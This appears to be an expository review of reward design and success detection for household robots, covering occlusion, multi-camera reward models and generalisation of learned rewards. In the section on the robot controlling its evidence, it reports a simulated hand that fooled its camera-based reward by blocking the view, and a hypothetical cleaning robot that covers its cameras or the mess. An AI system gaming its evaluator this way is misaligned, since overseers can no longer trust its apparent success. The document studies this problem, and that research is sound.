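Other tasks are easier to express with several signals. Suppose the owner wants the drawer open as quickly as possible, with at most a 1% chance of knocking over a glass. With a single reward, the designer has to choose how many seconds a knocked-over glass is worth, and the value that gives a 1% risk in one kitchen may give 3% in another. With separate signals for time and knocked-over glasses, the designer can state the limit directly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which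 a single reward can express tasks with several objectives or a particular attitude to risk.

For most household chores, the harder problem is probably that a true reward exists but is too complex for anyone to write down exactly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from this premise.

### Learning the reward from examples

The alternative to writing the reward is to learn it. The Stanford AI Lab post describes an early system called LOReL, which began with recordings of a robot arm at a desk, trying and often failing to do things such as open drawers. Crowd workers wrote a sentence about what the robot did in each video, if it did anything. A network then learned to judge whether the change between an earlier image and a later one fulfilled a written instruction. It trained on the correct descriptions as positive examples and shuffled ones as negative examples. A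 real robot that used this reward to plan had a 66% success rate across five tasks. It handled some rewording, but did not cope well with instructions for tasks outside its training data.

Nobody had to write a formula for the distance to the handle or choose weights, and the reward came from camera images instead of exact positions. But someone still has to decide which examples count as success. If the workers write "opened the drawer" when the drawer has moved five centimetres, the network will learn that five centimetres is enough. If the robot knocks over a glass on the way and nobody mentions it, that video becomes an example of opening a drawer correctly.

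## Judging success from the robot's own sensors

A robot has to detect success, whoever defines it, and laboratories usually measure the outcome with extra instruments. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras for tracking fluids, motion capture for objects and accelerometers for doors. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes one project that measured the angles of a door and its handle with an inertial sensor, and another that used motion capture to measure a four-legged robot's walking speed, which a robot can't easily measure with its onboard sensors.

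Researchers usually measure pouring with a scale. In *Guided Policy Search with Delayed Sensor Measurements* (2016), a robot poured into a bowl on a laboratory scale that was precise to a tenth of a gram, but its readings arrived 0.5 to 1 second late. At 20 grams per second, the readings lagged by 10 to 20 grams. The benchmark *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023) uses the number of grams scooped or poured as the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), a robot learned to insert a USB plug with the electrical connection as its only reward.

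The table gives a rough idea of what each of these would require in a home.

| Source of reward | What it measures | What a home would need |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensor | Angle of a door | A powered sensor on every door and lid |
| Motion capture | Positions of objects or the robot | Several calibrated cameras in every room, and usually markers on the objects |
| Scale | Weight poured or scooped | A scale under every cup, bowl and pan the robot fills |
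| Thermal camera | Where a liquid is | The camera, and liquids warmer or colder than their surroundings |
| Electrical contact | Whether a plug is connected | A circuit in each socket that reports to the robot |
| Simulator | Everything in the simulated scene | An exact model of the home, updated constantly |
| Person watching | Whatever the person can see | Someone present at every attempt |

Having to set up such instruments again for each new task, a problem Singh and colleagues point out, may be a bigger obstacle than their price. A sensor on a door doesn't help with folding a shirt. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) add that a sensor for the final outcome may give no feedback on the steps before it. They instead learned a door-opening reward from videos of a person's hand, and a real robot used that reward to learn to open the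 door.

Many projects now use instruments during training but not on the finished robot. In *FlowVLA* (2026), a scale under the receiving container supplies training labels and checks the final result. The deployed policy uses only a head camera, a wrist camera and a force sensor in the wrist.

### When success and failure look the same

A scene is partially observable when the robot's observations leave out part of the scene's state. Suppose two rollouts produce the same images and joint readings, but the drawer is open after one and shut after the other. A success measure computed from those observations has the same value for both rollouts, so it is wrong about one of them, even with a larger model or more training data.

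The size of the problem can be calculated. Let $S$ be 1 if a rollout succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let

$$q(o) = P(S = 1 \mid o)$$

be the share of successes among rollouts with observations $o$. If the judge calls them all successes, it is wrong about a share $1-q(o)$ of them. If it calls them all failures, it is wrong about $q(o)$. Even the best judge therefore has an error rate of

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\min\big(q(o),\, 1-q(o)\big)\big].$$

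Suppose the robot's arm hides the object at the end of 40 out of 100 rollouts, half of those 40 succeed, and nothing else in the images shows which ones. Even if a judge makes no errors on the other 60, it can only accept all 40 and make 20 false positives, reject all 40 and miss 20 successes, or guess and make 20 errors on average. Any judge that uses only the images will therefore be wrong at least 20% of the time on average.

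A low error rate can also be misleading. If 36 of the 40 hidden rollouts succeed, the minimum error falls to 4%, but a judge reaches that minimum only by accepting all 40, including the four failures that the arm hides.

Only more information can lower the minimum number of errors. Suppose the gripper's joint readings divide the 40 hidden rollouts into two groups of 20, with 18 successes in the first and 2 in the second. Accepting the first group and rejecting the second gives 4 errors instead of 20.

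The judge could also report that it can't tell. With the penalties used earlier, 20 for a failure and 2 for asking, carrying on after a hidden rollout brings an average penalty of 10, so the robot should ask. But none of the 27 evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested for their survey of reward models could report that evidence was missing. Given pairs of images with no evidence about the task, most evaluators still reported progress.

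### What cameras miss

The robot's arm tends to block the camera's view just as the task succeeds or fails, because that is when it is closest to the object. Liang and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of real robots by whether each view showed enough to judge the task. More than a third did not, although most of those showed part of the evidence.

They then tested how well models could judge whether progress had risen or fallen from good and poor views of the same moments in rollouts. The score is the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. Robometer's score dropped from 0.58 with a good view to 0.53 with a poor one, and that of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol dropped from 0.56 to 0.49.

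Moving the camera to make one task easier to judge can make another harder. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, trained a simulated robot to explore a desk, rewarding it for reaching scenes that a vision-language model rated as interesting. The simulator's standard camera looked down from above, and objects were often hidden. A side view showed the objects and the drawer better, but the lights that come on when the robot presses a button were harder to see, and the bin was barely visible. During exploration, objects landed in the bin by chance, mostly after rolling off the table, and the simulator counted these events from its privileged state. A judge limited to the side view would have had trouble telling a block in the bin from one on the floor.

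A flat image also loses depth. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cube on top of another cube can look similar to a cube behind it, though only the first is a successful stack. Movement towards the camera is also hard to see. If a gripper 60 centimetres away comes 5 centimetres closer, it looks about 9% larger but may hardly change position in the image.

Some properties aren't visible in an image from any angle. In *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, an unlabelled sample sits on a balance and the robot has to bring the total to, say, 180 grams. If the display reads 130, the robot should add the 50-gram weight, and if it reads 160, the 20-gram weight. Apart from the display, the scenes can look identical. At home, a pan may look the same at 40 and 90 degrees, and a jar lid may look the same whether it is tight or only set in place.

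Finally, the outcome can change when no camera is recording. In one of Liang and colleagues' videos, a robot putting books back knocks over the whole shelf after 19.6 seconds. A recording that stopped at 19 seconds would have missed this. Gaps between frames can also hide changes. Robometer, Liang and colleagues' reward model, reads at most eight frames from one camera by default in the open-source library LeRobot. Eight frames spread evenly over a minute are more than eight seconds apart, long enough for a drawer to roll shut and the robot to open it again.

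### Adding cameras

A second camera helps only if it shows something the first doesn't. If each camera's view of the object is blocked in 40% of rollouts, independently of the other, both views are blocked in 16%, and the minimum error in the earlier example falls from 20% to 8%. But if the arm blocks both views in the same rollouts, the minimum stays at 20%.

In the survey's tests, extra cameras raised the score of one Robo-Dopamine model from 0.48 to 0.57, and that of SOLE-R1, which reasons in words before scoring, from 0.51 to 0.55. A third model, Flora-Rewarder, did slightly worse with all the views tiled into a single picture than with one view. All five models that accepted each camera as a separate input did better with a poor main view plus two others than with a good main view alone.

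Sancaktar and colleagues used a second camera to filter their training labels. GPT-4 compared each pair of scenes twice, once from the right and once from the left, and the researchers kept only the pairs where both answers agreed, about 70% of 200,000. The left camera showed the drawer better, and after the filtering the robot used the drawer more but handled the ball and blocks less. Not all the disagreement came from the viewpoint, since the researchers used a different version of GPT-4 for each side.

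Averaging progress scores from two cameras can be less accurate than using the better camera alone. Suppose one camera's view shows a jammed drawer and is scored 0.5, while the other's shows mostly the arm and is scored 0.9. The average, 0.7, is less accurate than the first score. Tu and colleagues found this effect in Robometer on a simulated cube-picking task. Its scores from the best camera had a correlation of 0.79 with true progress, but averaging them with scores from the worst camera reduced the correlation to 0.43.

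AnyviewMeter adapts Robometer to read images from two cameras together. Robometer processes frames in sequence, and each frame can draw only on earlier ones. When two cameras take a picture at the same moment, the picture that comes first in the sequence can't draw on the other. AnyviewMeter lets each picture draw on the other while still blocking access to frames from later moments.

It also tells the model where each camera was. For every patch of an image, the system calculates the line of sight from the camera through that patch, and describes it by its direction $d$ and its moment

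$$m = c \times d,$$

where $c$ is the camera's position. Patches from two cameras can show the same point only if their lines of sight meet, and lines that meet always satisfy

$$d_1 \cdot m_2 + m_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.$$

With distances in metres, two lines that pass 20 centimetres apart at right angles give a sum of 0.2 or −0.2, so the patches can't show the same point. A sum of zero doesn't prove that they show the same point, because parallel lines also give zero and an object may block one of the views.

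On simulated cube stacking, averaging the scores of a conventionally adapted Robometer gave a mean error of about 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.046 for AnyviewMeter. Across four simulated tasks, AnyviewMeter reduced the error by 41% to 69%. Most of the gain came from processing the images together, and the camera geometry reduced the error by a further 10% to 14%. With only one camera, geometry reduced the error by 14% to 27%. Tu and colleagues note, however, that knowing where the camera is can't reveal what the arm blocks from view.

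The researchers also tested the system on a real arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. The conventionally adapted model had an average error of 0.104 from the fixed camera, 0.107 from the wrist camera and 0.103 when it averaged the two, so a wrist camera can be nearly as informative as a fixed one, at least for moving and stacking cups. AnyviewMeter's error was lower, at 0.081. But every real recording was a successful demonstration, and the researchers imitated setbacks by reversing, freezing or rewinding the videos, so the test doesn't show how well the system detects real failures. The system also needs calibrated cameras and a separately adapted model for each task, which is a serious limitation for a general-purpose robot.

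### Looking longer and looking again

A longer video can help if the object was visible earlier. Mohtasib, Ghalamzan and colleagues (2021) found mixed evidence for this in *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations*. They trained classifiers on five demonstrations per task, using only the onboard camera of Pepper, a humanoid robot. On kitchen tasks, a classifier that read single images was 82.4% accurate, while two that read ten images at a time reached 83.8% and 85.7%. On tasks from another dataset, the single-image classifier was more accurate, at 90.3% compared with about 86% for the other two.

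Their best classifier also used single images. It was additionally trained to estimate task progress and to cope with new backgrounds, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on the kitchen tasks. But the objects stayed within the camera's view, so a memory of earlier images could add little. The kitchen labels also made the problem easier. A person guided the robot's hands through each task and touched a sensor on its head when it was complete. Every image before the touch counted as a non-success, so these images showed unfinished work instead of failed attempts.

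A robot can also move its arm out of the way and look again. If this clears the view in 30 of the 40 hidden rollouts, 10 remain and the minimum error falls to 5%. For a robot that makes 200 attempts a day, a 3-second look after each attempt would add 10 minutes a day. Liang and colleagues list choosing or requesting a better view as an open research problem for reward models.

### Touch, force and testing the result

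Other onboard sensors can detect what the cameras miss. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a grasping project that judged success without instruments on the objects, using the position of the gripper's fingers and a comparison of images with and without the grasped object. If the fingers close completely, for example, they are holding nothing. The resulting policy succeeded in 96% of grasps, but this way of judging success can't determine whether the robot has opened a drawer or filled a cup.

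A robot can estimate weight from the force on its wrist. When 100 grams of water leave a jug it is holding, the load on the wrist falls by about 1 newton. But if 10 of those grams run down the outside of the jug onto the table, the load falls by the same amount, even though a scale under the cup would show that it had received only 90 grams.

*RoboCAP* (2024) puts electrodes in the gripper to sense a container's contents through its wall. A network uses the type of substance and a tenth of a second of readings to estimate how much weight has just left the container. The researchers checked these estimates against a scale under the target container. They poured five substances, including oil, rice and lentils, always from the same kind of plastic container. The sensor probably wouldn't work with a metal jug, because metal blocks electric fields.

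A robot can also test the result by tugging at a lid to see whether it is tight, or switching on a lamp to see whether it has power. *D&A* (2026), which uses vision-language models to describe a video and then assess it, includes an attempt to turn on a light bulb. Success in the assessment means a lit bulb, which requires the plug to be in the power strip and the switch to be on. The light is easy to see even when the plug's contacts are hard to see. In another example, the robot has to measure out 16 grams of coffee beans, and the model judges the attempt a failure because the scale in the video reads 14.8 grams.

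Testing has risks, since pulling a drawer to check that it is shut may open it. The robot also has to know which test suits the task. It can check a jar lid by twisting it and a shelf by pushing it gently, but neither test shows whether soup is hot enough.

### When the robot controls the evidence

A robot's actions affect what its sensors record. A wrist camera moves with the arm, and the arm can block the head camera's view. If the reward is computed from camera images, a policy can therefore increase it by changing either the scene or the view of it.

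In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using a reward model learned from people's preferences between short videos of the hand. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball without touching it. For example, fingers 4 centimetres apart and 50 centimetres from the camera span the same angle as a 6-centimetre ball 75 centimetres away, so the hand can seem to hold a ball that is 25 centimetres behind it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

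A fixed camera doesn't rule out such illusions, since the camera in this case was not on the hand. Using human judges doesn't rule them out either if the judges see only the camera's picture.

Amodei and colleagues had described a similar danger a year earlier. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can collect the reward without cleaning, either by covering its cameras or by covering the mess with something opaque.

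In principle, the reward can take the robot's ignorance into account. Instead of rewarding the absence of visible mess, the designer could reward the probability that the office is clean, given everything the robot has seen and done. If the office had a 50% chance of being clean before the robot covered its eyes, it still has a 50% chance afterwards. More generally,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[q_\pi(o)\big] = P_\pi(S = 1),$$

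where $q_\pi(o)$ is the share of successes among the rollouts that policy $\pi$ produces with observations $o$. The average score then equals the true success rate, and the robot gains nothing by hiding its failures. Amodei and colleagues noted that an equivalent reward based on observations and actions always exists, but that it is often too complicated to use.

One difficulty is that $q_\pi$ changes with the policy. Suppose a reward model learned from rollouts in which half the hidden attempts succeeded, so it scores any hidden attempt 0.5. A new policy opens a stiff drawer only 30% of the time. Its average score is 0.3 when the camera can see the drawer, but rises to 0.5 if the robot's arm blocks the view, even though the drawer opens no more often. The designer would have to update the model with the new policy's rollouts, using labels from someone who can see the drawer. Scoring every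 hidden rollout 0 would remove the incentive to block the camera but would also discourage the robot from reaching into the back of a cupboard.

### Must the sensors be on board?

Chen and colleagues require a reward function that depends "only on on-board sensor observations". Taken literally, this is too strict, because sensors outside the robot can sometimes help judge success. A factory can put a camera above a workstation where a robot does the same job for months. Some homes already have security cameras, and a connected refrigerator could signal whether its door is closed.

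Much of the evidence for current reward models also comes from cameras that a home robot might not have. Tu and colleagues combined the wrist camera with a fixed one in their real-world tests, and the videos in Liang and colleagues' survey came from up to three cameras on a standard testing platform. Results from well-placed cameras may overstate how well the models would work with cameras on a robot's head and wrist.

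Household cameras have limits too. They rarely show the inside of a drawer or a refrigerator, people block their view, and many owners won't want a robot company to have the pictures. A system such as AnyviewMeter also needs to know each camera's position, which changes if someone moves the camera while cleaning.

People can supply the missing judgement during training. Singh and colleagues gave a robot some pictures of successful outcomes and let it ask a person 25 to 75 times in each training run whether an image showed success. A classifier scored the images collected since the last question, and the robot asked about the one with the highest score. This exposes false positives, because the robot is trained to reach outcomes whose images score highly. The robot learned to put books on a shelf, drape cloth over an object and push mugs onto a coaster, with one to four hours of practice for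 each task.

At 50 questions per task, teaching a robot 100 chores this way would take 5,000 answers, which a company could collect more easily than a household. Asking people is less useful for planning, because nobody can judge hundreds of predicted videos before each movement. People who answer from the robot's own pictures, as they did in this experiment, also face the same minimum error as any other judge, and can only do better by looking at the scene in person.

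*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that in places without instruments, a robot must get its reward from its own sensor readings. A general-purpose robot can get information from a household's cameras, appliances and people where they are available, but it can't count on them in every home. It therefore needs a success measure that works with its own sensors alone and can indicate when their readings aren't enough to judge success.

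## Generalising across environments, objects and tasks

The new environments, objects and tasks in Chen and colleagues' argument each make a different demand on a reward model. In a new environment, it has to ignore irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the wall behind an open drawer. With a new object, it has to recognise the same function in a different form, such as a cupboard door that swings open instead of a drawer that slides open. With a new task, it has to judge success against a different goal, because a video that deserves full marks for "open the drawer" deserves none for "close the drawer". The task also determines which changes are irrelevant. A change in the lighting doesn't matter when the robot is opening a drawer, but it shows success when the task is to switch on a lamp.

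In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) define a task as a range of starting scenes, an instruction and a success function, and offer a finer classification of changes by what they affect. A visual change alters the robot's first camera image, a semantic change alters the instruction, and a behavioural change alters the movements that a competent robot would make. A change can be of more than one kind, which gives seven combinations, and Gao and colleagues divide those into 22 narrower types. They designed the scheme for policies, but it also helps show what a reward model has to do.

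| Change to "open the middle drawer" | Category | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The wall is a different colour | Visual | Ignore the change |
| "Pull out the middle drawer" | Semantic | Recognise the same goal in new words |
| The drawer is stiffer but looks the same | Behavioural | Nothing new |
| The drawer is wider and deeper | Visual and behavioural | Recognise the same function in a new shape |
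| "Knock on the middle drawer" | Semantic and behavioural | Understand a new goal |
| "Open the bread bin", in a kitchen that has one | All three | Recognise opening in a new kind of object |

A stiff drawer is harder for the policy than for the reward model, because the robot has to pull it differently, but once open it looks the same as a drawer that slides easily.

Success under one type of change may be a poor predictor of success under another. Gao and colleagues ran 885 trials of vision-language-action models on a real robot. Models that performed well under one visual change tended to perform well under others, with an average correlation of 0.84. Between different categories of change, the average correlation was 0.02. The models did poorly with most semantic changes, even though they were built on language models. These results cover only a few policies, but they are a reason to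 test a reward model separately on new scenes, objects and goals.

### Whether a policy can go further than its reward

Chen and colleagues write that unless reward functions generalise across environments and tasks, a robot "cannot hope to use them to learn generalizable multi-task policies". The strongest form of this claim is that a policy cannot generalise further than the reward it learned from.

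A robot that is learning in a new place needs a reward that works there. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compared the scores that several rewards gave to a successful rollout in an unfamiliar scene. A learned reward that had not been trained on the scene gave meaningless scores, so a robot practising there with that reward would have had nothing to learn from.

A policy doesn't need its reward once training is over. A position sensor attached to one drawer can't score any other drawer, but a robot that practises with that sensor may still get better at opening drawers in general.

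In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transfer in simulation. They trained OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, to put objects into receptacles, rewarding it for completing stages of the task. They used 16 objects and 16 tables for training, then tested the policy on nine new objects, 16 new receptacles and five new tables. Compared with a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations, theirs coped much better with new starting positions and with objects that moved during the attempt. It did moderately better with new objects and instructions, and about equally well with new backgrounds and textures.

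Humanoid, a robotics company in London, found something similar on real robots, according to The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026). Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* describes a robot that takes items from a cluttered container and hands them to a person. The robot practised with bottles of water for about three days, earning a reward for each success. Its success rate with bottles rose from 80% to 98%, and it completed 85% more handovers per hour. Handovers per hour also rose by 40% for snack cans and 13% for small soft bags, which the robot had not handled during this practice.

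These are a developer's figures for its own product. The cans and bags were also new to the reward but not to the starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations that included them. The robot may have learned a faster, cleaner way of grasping and applied it to objects it could already pick up. Humanoid suggests that the gain on bags was small partly because the robot was already good at them, and partly because they need a grasping strategy it could not practise on bottles. Liu and colleagues' simulated tests on nine new objects are better evidence that skills can transfer to unfamiliar objects.

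A policy can fail to generalise even when its reward does. One reward in *RoboScape-R* was computed from the simulator's physical state and worked correctly in an unfamiliar scene. In the examples shown, the policy trained with that reward failed there, and only a policy trained with a reward computed by a learned world model succeeded.

The way a policy learns from its reward also affects how well it generalises. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) added training objectives to PPO, a common policy gradient method. Average success in scenes with new textures, lighting, target positions or clutter rose from 77.9% to 87.0% for OpenVLA and from 46.3% to 62.9% for π0.5.

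The strongest form of the claim is therefore false. The reward limits where a robot can practise and plan, but the policy may carry what it has learned to other places, where it may still need a measure of success. Humanoid, for example, counts it as a failure if the robot reports a pick it didn't make. The company also wants its robots to keep learning at customers' sites, using a supervisor's interventions as signs of failure. That reward would work with any object the supervisor can judge, but only while somebody is supervising.

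### Whether judging is easier than doing

Even where a policy depends on its reward, the reward may not be the main obstacle, because judging a task can be easier than doing it. Someone who can't juggle can still see when a juggler drops a ball. Researchers working on language models call this the generation-verification gap, and use one model to check another's answers. *EVE* (2025) applies the idea to robots, using several ready-made models to check and adjust the actions a policy proposes.

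*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* provides stronger evidence. Its authors trained a network on demonstrations to predict both the next action and the number of steps left until the goal. If $d(o, g)$ is the predicted number of steps, the reward for an action is the reduction in that number:

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g).$$

The robot then practised with this reward. An attempt ended when the predicted number of steps fell below a small threshold, when time ran out, or when a human operator stopped it. On LanguageTable, a set of tabletop tasks, adding 10% more robot time for practice raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. The robots also learned skills well beyond those demonstrated. The policy and the reward were initially learned from the same data, so the reward seems to have generalised further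 than the policy.

A reward model may not need to generalise very far if it can learn each new task from a few demonstrations, but the number of demonstrations grows with the number of tasks. Robohub's interview about ReWiND, a system for adapting policies to new tasks, describes a reward model trained on five demonstrations per task from the place where the robot will work. A factory with three tasks could easily provide 15 demonstrations, but a household with 100 chores would have to provide 500, and probably more after moving house. ReWiND is also meant to handle further tasks without new demonstrations, which requires its reward model to generalise.

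The main reply to both arguments is that a reward model has to judge whatever the learning policy tries, including failures that nobody demonstrated. A policy needs only one reliable way to open a drawer. The reward model has to recognise that way and also reject slipped grips, jammed drawers and anything else the policy produces. Its error rate therefore depends on the policy $\pi$:

$$\varepsilon(\pi) = P_{\tau \sim \pi}\big(\hat S(\tau, g) \ne S(\tau, g)\big),$$

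where $\hat S$ is the model's verdict on a rollout $\tau$ and $S$ is the correct one.

A reward model also has to generalise to new behaviour, even when the environment, objects and task stay the same. Suppose a robot is learning to open a kitchen drawer, and its reward model misjudges 80% of the rollouts in which the gripper slips off the handle and the arm completes the pulling motion without it, but only 1% of all others. If slips make up 2% of the rollouts in the test set, the model's error rate there is about 2.6%. If a new policy slips in 40% of its attempts to open the same drawer, the error rate rises to about 33%.

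*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. RoboMonkey, an earlier system, uses a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to choose among a policy's proposed actions. When the researchers combined it with the policy π0, the combination failed on most tasks and often did worse than π0 alone. They attribute this to the model's training on comparisons of OpenVLA's actions, which differ considerably from π0's, and to its judging single steps, whereas π0 plans several steps together. They still favour verification, and their own verifier worked with π0.

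Some reward models can detect a robot's mistakes. In one example from *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, the predicted number of remaining steps rose when a robot dropped a peg it was about to insert. In another, the prediction became much less certain as soon as a part began to slip from the gripper, although the slip was barely visible in one camera and invisible in the others. These selected examples show that such judgements are possible, but not how often the model gets them right.

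### Learning a reward by comparing videos

A reward model that has to work in many places needs varied training data. In 2021 robots had produced little of it, but videos of people were far more plentiful. *Concept2Robot* (Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2020) had already used such videos to compute a reward. It took a classifier trained on videos of people to name actions such as closing something, and applied it to videos of a simulated robot. The robot's reward was the classifier's score for the action it had been told to perform. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task, then trained a single policy to imitate them all, and it learned a large share of the 78 tasks. But the classifier had a fixed list of actions, so it couldn't provide a reward for any others.

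Chen and colleagues avoided the list by training a network, the Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD), to judge whether two videos show the same task. A person can then specify a new task by recording a video of it.

1. Choose a video $d_i$ at random. Half the time it shows a robot, and otherwise a person.
2. Choose another video of the same task, $d_i'$, and a video of a different task, $d_j$. Either can show a person or a robot.
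3. Convert each video into a list of numbers with a video encoder, a network trained beforehand on human videos and then left unchanged.
4. Use a small second network to compare the lists and give each pair a similarity score $R_\theta$ between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the second network so that $R_\theta(d_i, d_i')$ rises and $R_\theta(d_i, d_j)$ falls.

Some pairs combine a video of a robot opening a drawer with one of a person opening a box. To score these pairs correctly, the network has to base its score on what the two videos have in common, not on the hand, the gripper or the room.

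The loss that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log R_\theta(d_i, d_i') + \log\big(1 - R_\theta(d_i, d_j)\big)\Big].$$

The published formula is missing a minus sign. According to the text, training minimises this formula, but minimising it as printed would train the network to give the wrong answers. With the minus sign, the loss is 0.33 if the network gives 0.9 to a matching pair and 0.2 to a mismatched one, and 3.91 if it gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Without the minus sign, these losses become −0.33 and −3.91, so the wrong answers have the lower loss.

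The human videos came from Something-Something-V2, a public dataset of 220,837 clips of people performing 174 basic actions with everyday objects. Chen and colleagues used up to 15 of those actions to train the comparison, with 853 to 3,170 clips for each. For the simulated robot, they added 120 demonstrations of each of three tasks, though 20 per task worked nearly as well. They produced these demonstrations with a planner that used a separate, hand-designed reward for each task, so they still had to write some rewards by hand.

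The reward for a new task is the similarity between a video of a person doing the task and a video of the robot. In the experiments, the robot used this reward to plan from predicted video.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The simulated robot worked at a table with a drawer, a tap, a cup and a coffee machine. Chen and colleagues first tested it on familiar tasks in three new versions of the scene. The first had new colours, the second also had a new camera angle, and the third also had a new arrangement of objects. Adding human videos to the robot videos in the training data raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average.

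The test of new tasks used the original scene, but the comparison network was trained on different tasks, such as opening the drawer. The table gives the success rates on three tasks not in this training data.

| Training videos | Close drawer | Turn tap right | Push cup away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movements) | 20% | 9% | 32% | 20% |
| Robot only | 67% | 1% | 30% | 33% |
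| Robot and 3 human tasks | 66% | 19% | 40% | 42% |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 59% | 17% | 56% | 44% |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 58% | 53% | 55% | 55% |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 32% | 49% | 57% | 46% |

When the reward was trained only on robot videos, the robot closed the drawer fairly often but almost never turned the tap. Chen and colleagues suspect that this reward sent the arm to the same part of the table whatever the task. If so, the robot's success with the drawer doesn't show that the reward could recognise the goal. When the training data also included human videos of nine tasks, the robot succeeded more than half the time on all three test tasks.

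They also trained a policy to imitate the robot demonstrations, with a video showing which task to do. It averaged 15% on the new tasks, less than random movement. In the tests with familiar tasks, it tended to repeat one movement whatever the video showed. This fits the idea that judging whether a task has been done generalises more easily than doing it, but the comparison is uneven because the planner also had a video predictor trained on 10,000 episodes of random movement in the test scene.

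For the real-robot test, the researchers trained the network on videos of a small arm, a WidowX200, in a scene with a filing cabinet, then replaced the cabinet with a toy kitchen. The robot had to close the kitchen door, a familiar kind of task, and push a tissue box to the left, although its training had covered only pushing to the right. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts.

| Training videos | Close kitchen door | Push box left (new task) |
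|---|---|---|
| None (random movements) | 5 | 5 |
| Robot only, task shown by a person | 5 | 6 |
| Robot only, task shown by a robot | 5 | 8 |
| Robot and 2 human tasks | 7 | 7 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 13 | 14 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 9 | 11 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 10 | 9 |

With the Concept2Robot classifier and the same planner, the robot closed the door in 4 of 20 attempts. The classifier could not be used for the new task, because a video can't add to the list of actions it recognises.

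The best result on the new task was 14 successes, against 6 or 8 with robot videos alone. With so few attempts, the difference between 14 and 8 is weak evidence. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The evidence is stronger with both tasks combined, where the version with six human tasks succeeded 27 times in 40 and the better robot-only version 13 times. But six was the best of the four amounts of human data the researchers tried. The versions with nine and twelve human tasks succeeded 20 and 19 times.

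More human data helped only up to a point. In simulation, the network's accuracy at matching held-out videos fell from 99% with robot videos alone to 89% with 12 human tasks, because the comparisons became harder. Yet the network trained on robot videos alone was the least useful for planning in new scenes. A reward model's accuracy on data that resembles its training set can be a poor guide to how well it will generalise.

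### What these tests leave open

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were coarse. The tissue box only had to end up clearly to the left of where it started. In the simulator's units, the drawer started at 0.07 and counted as closed below 0.05. Neither task tests whether the network can distinguish a nearly closed drawer from a closed one. The training labels don't cover that distinction either, since they record which task a video shows, not whether an attempt succeeded.

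Only the reward had to work in the new scene without further training. The real robot's video predictor learned from 58,500 frames from the original scene and another 21,000 from the scene with the toy kitchen. Collecting the frames took about 75 hours, though nobody had to control the robot. A household would have to let a new robot collect data by moving its arm around in the kitchen before it could plan there.

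The new tasks were also not entirely new to the system. Chen and colleagues removed them from the comparison network's training data, but the video encoder had already been trained on all of Something-Something-V2, which includes videos of people closing things and pushing them from right to left. The experiment shows that the comparison network can extend to a task missing from its own training data when the encoder has been trained on examples of that task.

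None of the tests isolated new objects either. The simulated scenes changed the colours, camera angle and layout but kept the same drawer, tap and cup. In the real-robot tests, the toy kitchen was a new object but came with a new scene, and the tissue box had already been in the original scene. The results therefore support the claims about new environments and, with the reservation about the encoder, new tasks. The original argument also covers objects, but the results don't show how well the reward handles a new object in a familiar scene.

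Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) argue in *GIFT* that learned rewards often fail in new settings because they depend on accidental features of the training data. Suppose someone teaches a robot to keep a mug of coffee away from a laptop. A reward based on appearance might extend the rule to an empty mug but not to a vase full of water, although only the vase could spill. GIFT uses a language model to infer the person's intent from behaviour they preferred and behaviour they rejected, then uses that intent to decide how the reward should apply to a new object. On four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT chose the better of two behaviours more reliably than methods that relied on visual or semantic similarity.

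### New words and new goals

A person can also specify a task in words, which is easier than recording a video. LOReL, which learned from crowd workers' descriptions, checks whether the change between two images matches an instruction. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, trained it with a loss of the same form as DVD's, and the loss as published is missing the same minus sign.

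Nair and colleagues created negative examples by pairing videos with the wrong descriptions and by swapping a video's first and last images. The swapped examples teach the model that "open the drawer" doesn't describe a drawer closing. Leaving them out reduced average success on the real robot from 66% to 36%. Without them, the robot could still reach for a marker or a cabinet, but it opened the left drawer in 30% of attempts instead of 90% and never opened the right one. The model had apparently learned to associate an instruction with the object it named, but not with what should happen to that object.

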